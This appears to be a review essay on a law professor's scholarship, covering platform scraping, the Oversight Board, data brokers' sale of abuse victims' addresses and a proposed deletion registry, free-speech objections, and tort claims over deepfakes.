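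Kadri's two articles came out before these suits, and the closest example in *Digital Gatekeepers* is Clearview. Chander, not Kadri, asked whether a company should be able to train its AI on LinkedIn's public network. Kadri's reasoning doesn't transfer easily to the suits because he was mostly defending researchers and small companies against giant platforms, and some of the companies that now scrape for AI training are richer than the websites they scrape.

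### Facebook's "Supreme Court"

Kadri's other major criticism of platforms concerns how they describe their own power, and it responds to Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek objects to a picture of content moderation where a platform writes rules like a legislature, moderators apply them to one post at a time, and users appeal as they would in court. She thinks this picture leads regulators to demand individual appeals, although the important decisions are made much earlier, in the design of the whole system. On Facebook alone, users were posting about 510,000 comments a minute, so even an excellent appeals body could review almost none of the decisions about them. Douek wants regulators to examine the design choices that affect every post.

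In *Juridical Discourse for Platforms*, Kadri (2022) accepts Douek's criticism but puts more of the blame on the companies. Douek concentrates on scholars and lawmakers who repeat the misleading picture, while Kadri argues that platforms promote it because it makes their power look legitimate and helps them resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg called Facebook's Oversight Board a kind of Supreme Court, and some people later proposed one for the whole industry. Kadri had helped spread the comparison in his 2018 opinion pieces, so the later article partly corrects his own hopes for the board.

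Journalists also spread the metaphor. In *Constitutional metaphors*, Cowls, Darius and colleagues (2024) traced the rise of the "supreme court" label in news coverage and questioned how well it fits. A company can benefit from a metaphor without controlling everyone who uses it, so Kadri's account of the motive is easier to accept than a claim that platforms caused the whole discussion. The board has also achieved more than a pure publicity exercise would. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) found that it had achieved meaningful independence and brought about real reforms at Meta, though her title shows that she remained sceptical.

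Newton Minow, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Kennedy, and his daughter Martha Minow, a Harvard law professor, replied to both scholars. Minow and Minow (2023), in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, conceded that self-regulation tends to serve companies and protect the largest ones, as Kadri had warned. But they thought Congress was unlikely to act soon and feared that government rules would suppress speech. They wanted companies to set standards together, starting with goals that have broad support, such as protecting children and preventing extreme harassment. They cited a survey in which 47% of Americans preferred that independent boards review platforms' content decisions, compared with 18% who preferred the companies and 5% who preferred the federal government.

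Minow and Minow's point about Congress is strong, since Kadri's proposals for scraping also depend on Congress. Their examples support their case less well. The body that supervises American securities dealers works under a federal agency that can review its disciplinary decisions. American broadcasters adopted a code in 1952 largely to satisfy the government's demand that they serve the public interest, then dropped it after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case. Minow and Minow report that self-regulation works best when companies face outside monitoring, possible enforcement and the threat of private lawsuits. American social media companies face much less of that pressure because Section 230, a federal law, protects them from most suits over what their users post.

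## Digital abuse, data brokers and deepfakes

A stalker targeted Kadri as he entered the job market, when he was already studying subjects related to abuse through technology. According to the University of Georgia, the experience inspired him to do more research on such abuse.

In *Networks of Empathy*, Kadri (2020) looks mainly beyond the law, to software design and social norms. He does so because some digital abuse is hard to prosecute or sue over, and because people often trivialise it or underestimate how common it is. Design can help before a case reaches court, for example if a phone warns its owner that someone else can see her location. Norms affect whether anyone takes a victim seriously when she asks for help.

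Kadri wants both to start from empathy, which means trying to feel what victims feel by listening to their stories. He asks technology companies to think about abuse when they design products and write policies. According to the Dean Rusk International Law Center, he also wants them to hire and consult a more diverse range of people, including some in the Global South, and he urges men in particular to speak out. His essay also addresses police officers, educators and employers, any of whom a victim may turn to first. An officer who simply tells her to stay offline, for instance, penalizes her for someone else's conduct.

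Kadri writes in his abstract that "by some accounts" 95% of domestic-abuse cases involve technology. The abstract doesn't name the accounts or define involvement, which could range from a threatening text to hidden spyware. *Handle with Care* (2021), a law review article, reports a survey in which 88% of more than 350 domestic-violence service providers had handled cases involving the misuse of technology. A provider counted toward the 88% even if it had handled only one such case, so the survey supports the claim that technology is a common part of domestic abuse, but not that it features in 95% of cases.

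Companies can also ignore appeals to empathy, and Kadri's later work concerns an industry with little reason to heed them.

### How an abuser buys an address

A woman who leaves an abusive partner and moves to another city will probably register to vote, order things online and use apps that record her location. Data brokers, which sell personal information about people who are usually not their customers, collect all of this by requesting public records, copying public websites and buying data from other companies. A broker can then use her name and date of birth to match the new records to an old profile, which may already list her relatives, phone numbers and employer. Her former partner can buy the updated profile, including her new address, with a credit card.

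Kadri's *Brokered Abuse* (2024), first published as a journal article in 2023, begins with the 1999 murder of Amy Boyer. Her stalker, Liam Youens, bought her work address from a broker for $109 and shot her dead there. He had also paid $30 for her home address and $45 for her Social Security number. Prices have since fallen. In 2013 a man bought Judge Timothy Corrigan's home address for less than $2 and fired at the house, missing the judge's head by 1.6 inches.

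Kadri finds gaps in four kinds of law. Laws against stalking or doxing (publishing someone's personal details so that others can harass them) usually apply after the harm, and some require proof that the broker meant to cause it. A broker that sells to anyone without asking questions has no such intent, so these laws reward brokers for not asking. Registration laws like Vermont's identify brokers to regulators but don't hide anyone's address. Limits on collecting data often exempt public records. Rights to conceal information come closest to helping. But even under California's programme for abuse victims, which requires brokers to hide a home address for four years, each victim must approach the companies one by one.

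He thinks this process can itself cause trauma, because a victim has to keep revisiting the abuse to explain why she wants to hide. The claim is plausible, and research from the Cornell clinic where he works shows that technology can revive earlier trauma. But that research wasn't about opting out of brokers' databases, and Kadri acknowledges that the connection needs more study.

Abuse victims can find it hard to get their information removed from data brokers' sites. In *Brokering Safety*, Sharma, Kadri and Adler (2026) describe "Ella", whom they interviewed in 2022. She changed her name, phone number, city and career after a former boyfriend nearly killed her, yet she kept finding herself on people-search sites. Some brokers ask for a copy of an identity document before removing anything, so a victim may have to give a broker more information than it already had. *Consumer Reports* found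 estimates that a full round of requests takes between six working days and two weeks of full-time work. Removal services make the requests for a fee, which starts at $129 a year for one service, but they don't work well. When *Consumer Reports* tested several, it found that four months later every participant still appeared on some of the 13 sites it checked.

### One request for every broker

In a 2022 abstract, which the blog barnoldlaw (2022) quoted, Kadri proposed a remedy, "interoperable obscurity", which would let a person hide her information at every broker with a single request. He left it out of *Brokered Abuse* and later developed it with Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, and Sam Adler, a student there.

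California passed the Delete Act in 2023, creating a single portal for deletion requests. A similar federal bill, also called the DELETE Act, hasn't passed. Sharma, Kadri and Adler welcome both but think they would fail many victims. California's law exempts public records, which abusers often use to find people. It also lets brokers wait up to 45 days between checks of the portal, and the federal bill would allow 31. Neither lets victims sue. They also object that neither requires brokers to keep deleted data from returning, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that both create continuing obligations.

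Their alternative works like the federal Do Not Call Registry, where people list a phone number once and telemarketers have to check the list:

- A victim of stalking, domestic violence or certain other abuse signs one sworn statement. She doesn't need a police report.
- A government agency stores coded versions of details such as her name and date of birth, and brokers compare their files with the list.
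- Brokers stop selling anything that identifies her, including public records and information about relatives or roommates that could lead to her.
- They check new data as it arrives, and warn the companies that supplied or bought her information.

Brokers would pay for the system through registration fees. A broker that claimed an exception would have to prove that it applied and hide the information during the dispute. The authors put the burden on brokers because these companies profit from the risk and can reduce it more cheaply than victims can. Kadri relied on persuasion in 2020, but here the authors don't expect brokers to volunteer, since the public barely knows they exist and can't easily shame them.

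The agency would match names using hashing, which turns a name into a string of characters that doesn't directly reveal it. This is difficult because an ordinary hash changes completely if one letter changes, so "Catherine" and "Katherine" would look unrelated. The authors suggest techniques that tolerate small differences and keep a broker from learning about people it doesn't already have on file. But a broker would still learn from each match that someone in its files has sworn she is a victim of abuse, and the law would have to stop brokers from using that sensitive information for anything else.

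Other scholars think the plan is too modest. Sylvain (2026), in *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, objects that it still deals with harm one person at a time and leaves companies free to collect the data. He would rather let companies collect only what they need for a stated purpose. Cofone (2026), in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, stresses that data systems can reconstruct and predict facts about people, which is a problem for any right that covers only existing records. The registry partly addresses this by covering roommates and relatives, though a broker would still have to recognise which records point to the victim.

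Sylvain is right about the cause, but Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither. A registry could help someone who is in danger now. Sharma, Kadri and Adler say lawmakers should probably pursue other reforms as well, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

### After the Minnesota killings

In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. Adler, Kadri and Sharma (2025) report in *Brokered Violence* that police found a handwritten list of 11 people-search sites in the suspect's car. In *Lawfare* that August, they specified that their proposal would require brokers to check the registry at least once a day and remove a registered person's information within 24 hours.

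The killings also exposed a gap in the proposal, because a politician who hadn't suffered stalking or domestic abuse couldn't have registered. Adler and colleagues therefore suggested that lawmakers consider opening the registry to everyone. That would have covered Hortman but would weaken one of their main legal arguments. *Brokering Safety* says the two DELETE Acts are vulnerable under the First Amendment partly because they cover everybody, and that a law limited to abuse victims would be more likely to survive a challenge.

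### Free speech and public records

Brokers argue that the First Amendment protects them because they sell truthful information, much of it already public. Some precedent supports them. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) and *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court protected news organisations that had published rape victims' names taken from official records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing.

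Sharma, Kadri and Adler reply first that a dossier may not count as speech. They borrow Robert Post's example of a navigation chart, which sailors rely on as a product rather than a contribution to public debate. Kadri used Post's theory in 2019 to argue for more protection for artists, but here it supports less protection for brokers. The claim that dossiers may not be speech is probably the weakest part of their case, since the Court in *Sorrell* treated creating and sharing information as speech.

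They have a stronger argument that a dossier is commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily. In *Brooks v. Thomson Reuters*, a court distinguished journalists, who inform the public, from a company selling files to private buyers. They also say their law would survive the strictest constitutional test because it protects people from violence and covers only those who need it. The sworn statement weakens that last claim. It spares victims from producing documents, but nobody would check it, so a broker could argue that the law covers anyone willing to sign.

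They rely on *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) for the difference between scattered records and a single file. In that case, the Supreme Court said that a computerised summary threatens privacy in a way that papers spread across many courthouses don't. The case is useful support for the idea of obscurity, but it was about whether the government had to release a file under the Freedom of Information Act. It didn't decide whether the government can punish a company for selling one.

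New Jersey's Daniel's Law is a more direct test. It lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and a federal trial judge upheld it against brokers' objections. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the state's highest court also applied it to a journalist who wanted to publish the address of a police director living far from the city he served. The ruling suggests that courts will accept some limits on publishing addresses, but also shows that a privacy law can affect legitimate reporting.

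Cinnamon (2025), in *You Have the Right to be Deleted*, thinks even California's broader law is constitutional, though she expects brokers to challenge it. If she is right, the authors may have narrowed their proposal more than necessary.

### Can scraping stay legal?

Brokers gather some of their information by scraping, which Kadri defended in two earlier articles. He can support both scraping and the registry law as a matter of policy because the law would forbid selling information that identifies a registered victim, but not collecting public web pages. A researcher could still scrape thousands of profiles to test a platform for discrimination and publish the results. The law would also cover platforms that sell identifiable data, which fits Kadri's complaint in *Digital Gatekeepers* that platforms escape the privacy rules they enforce against others.

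His constitutional arguments are harder to reconcile. In *Platforms as Blackacres* he argued that the First Amendment should protect people who gather public information. But if a collection of facts isn't speech until someone uses it to express something, a journalist's scraped data may have no protection while she is still collecting it. Kadri could answer that the journalist aims to contribute to public debate and a broker doesn't. Courts would then have to judge purposes, and some organisations have both kinds. The registry's definition of a broker includes anyone who sells or licenses identifiable information, which could cover a newspaper with a paid archive. The proposal includes an exception for activity the First Amendment protects, but gives little detail about its limits.

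Kadri doesn't fully resolve this. He puts off most free-speech questions in *Brokered Abuse*, and *Brokering Safety* mentions his scraping articles only in footnotes. In *Brokered Abuse* he even cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the ruling that helped scrapers of public pages, as one reason limits on collection don't stop brokers.

Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor who writes about privacy, sees more value than Kadri does in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which he wants to narrow. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, she thinks Facebook could have used the Act against Clearview AI's scraping if it had noticed in time. That may be true, but people's privacy would still have depended on Facebook's willingness to sue, which Kadri objects to.

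A general right to obscurity would cause more trouble for open access than the registry would. Anderson's *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* defends the rule that people have no privacy in what they do in public, and cites citizens whom police arrested for filming misconduct. The registry wouldn't affect those citizens, because they weren't selling files on anyone. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, want the law to protect obscurity much more widely, so they have to answer Anderson's objection more fully than Kadri does.

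### Testimony in Congress and Massachusetts

Kadri appeared as an expert witness before the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology in May 2022, at a hearing on several communications bills. The one closest to his work, the Safe Connections Act, lets survivors of abuse separate their phone line from a plan shared with the abuser. It became law that December. Sharma, Kadri and Adler later used it as a model for deciding who could join their registry.

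In June 2023 he testified to a Massachusetts committee in support of the Location Shield Act, which would ban companies from selling the location of people's phones. It didn't pass that session. He supported it again in April 2025, along with the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act, a broader bill on how companies collect and use personal information. The state Senate passed a version of the broader bill that September and sent it to the House. This testimony partly answers Sylvain, since both bills would restrict companies before any victim has to ask for help.

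### Sexual speech and technology companies

Kadri is more wary when companies use safety to justify controlling sexual speech and images. He and the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin wrote *Safe Sex in the Age of Big Tech Feminism*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. According to the Dean Rusk International Law Center, the project examines how large technology companies have adopted particular strands of feminism to gain and justify this control. The project follows on from his criticism of Facebook's "Supreme Court".

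The criticism is in slight tension with *Brokering Safety*, which praises StopNCII, a service that helps platforms block intimate images shared without consent. The two positions are compatible if the person pictured makes the decision, because a platform that blocks an image at her request follows her choice, while a platform that bans all nudity decides for everyone.

Kadri and Dvoskin also worked on "Cyberflashing", a paper about new laws against sending nude images without the recipient's consent. Texas made this a crime in 2019, and California has let recipients sue since 2023. Lawmakers have to decide whether lack of consent is enough or whether the sender must also have meant to cause distress. A rule based only on consent is simpler for victims, but it could punish someone who misjudged a flirtation. Kadri presented the paper in Frankfurt in 2023, though his CV lists *Safe Sex* for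 what appears to be the same event and doesn't list "Cyberflashing" as a publication. He and Dvoskin may have combined the two projects.

### Suing over a deepfake

Kadri wrote *Deepfake Torts* with Sonja West, a First Amendment scholar at Georgia, for a 2025 symposium in the *Journal of Tort Law*. American courts developed most of the relevant torts long before deepfakes existed, and some fit deepfake cases much better than others.

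For example, a former student might use a teacher's staff photograph to make a fake sexual video of her and send it to parents. If the parents believe it is real, she has a good defamation claim, because the video conveys a false statement of fact that damages her reputation. In states that recognise false light, which covers highly offensive false portrayals, that claim may also work. Both claims become much weaker if the student labels the video as AI-generated, because the parents then know it is fake, even though the teacher may feel just as humiliated.

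Intentional infliction of emotional distress fits the labelled video better because it doesn't always require that anyone was fooled. She would have to prove outrageous conduct and severe distress, which is difficult but possible on these facts. A politician would find it harder. Since *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), public figures who sue over a publication on this ground must also show a false statement of fact made with actual malice, so an obvious parody is usually protected.

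Two privacy torts fit the teacher's case badly. Public disclosure of private facts requires a true fact, and the event in the video never happened. Intrusion requires the student to have invaded her private space or affairs, but he used a photograph that the school had published. The right of publicity mainly protects commercial interests, so it would suit a celebrity whose cloned voice appears in an advertisement better than it suits the teacher.

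Even a strong claim may be of little use to a victim if the deepfake's maker is anonymous or has no money, and Section 230 usually prevents the victim from suing the platform instead. Congress addressed part of the problem in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

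Kadri has also studied deepfakes with researchers outside law. His CV lists a $147,688 University of Georgia grant for 2024–25 to develop social and technical responses with colleagues in computing, government, journalism and international affairs. His Florence fellowship was meant to extend this work to Europe, according to the Dean Rusk International Law Center. European law relies less on private lawsuits. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, with some exceptions, and a 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The directive would help the teacher more than the disclosure rule, because the video would still humiliate her if it were labelled.
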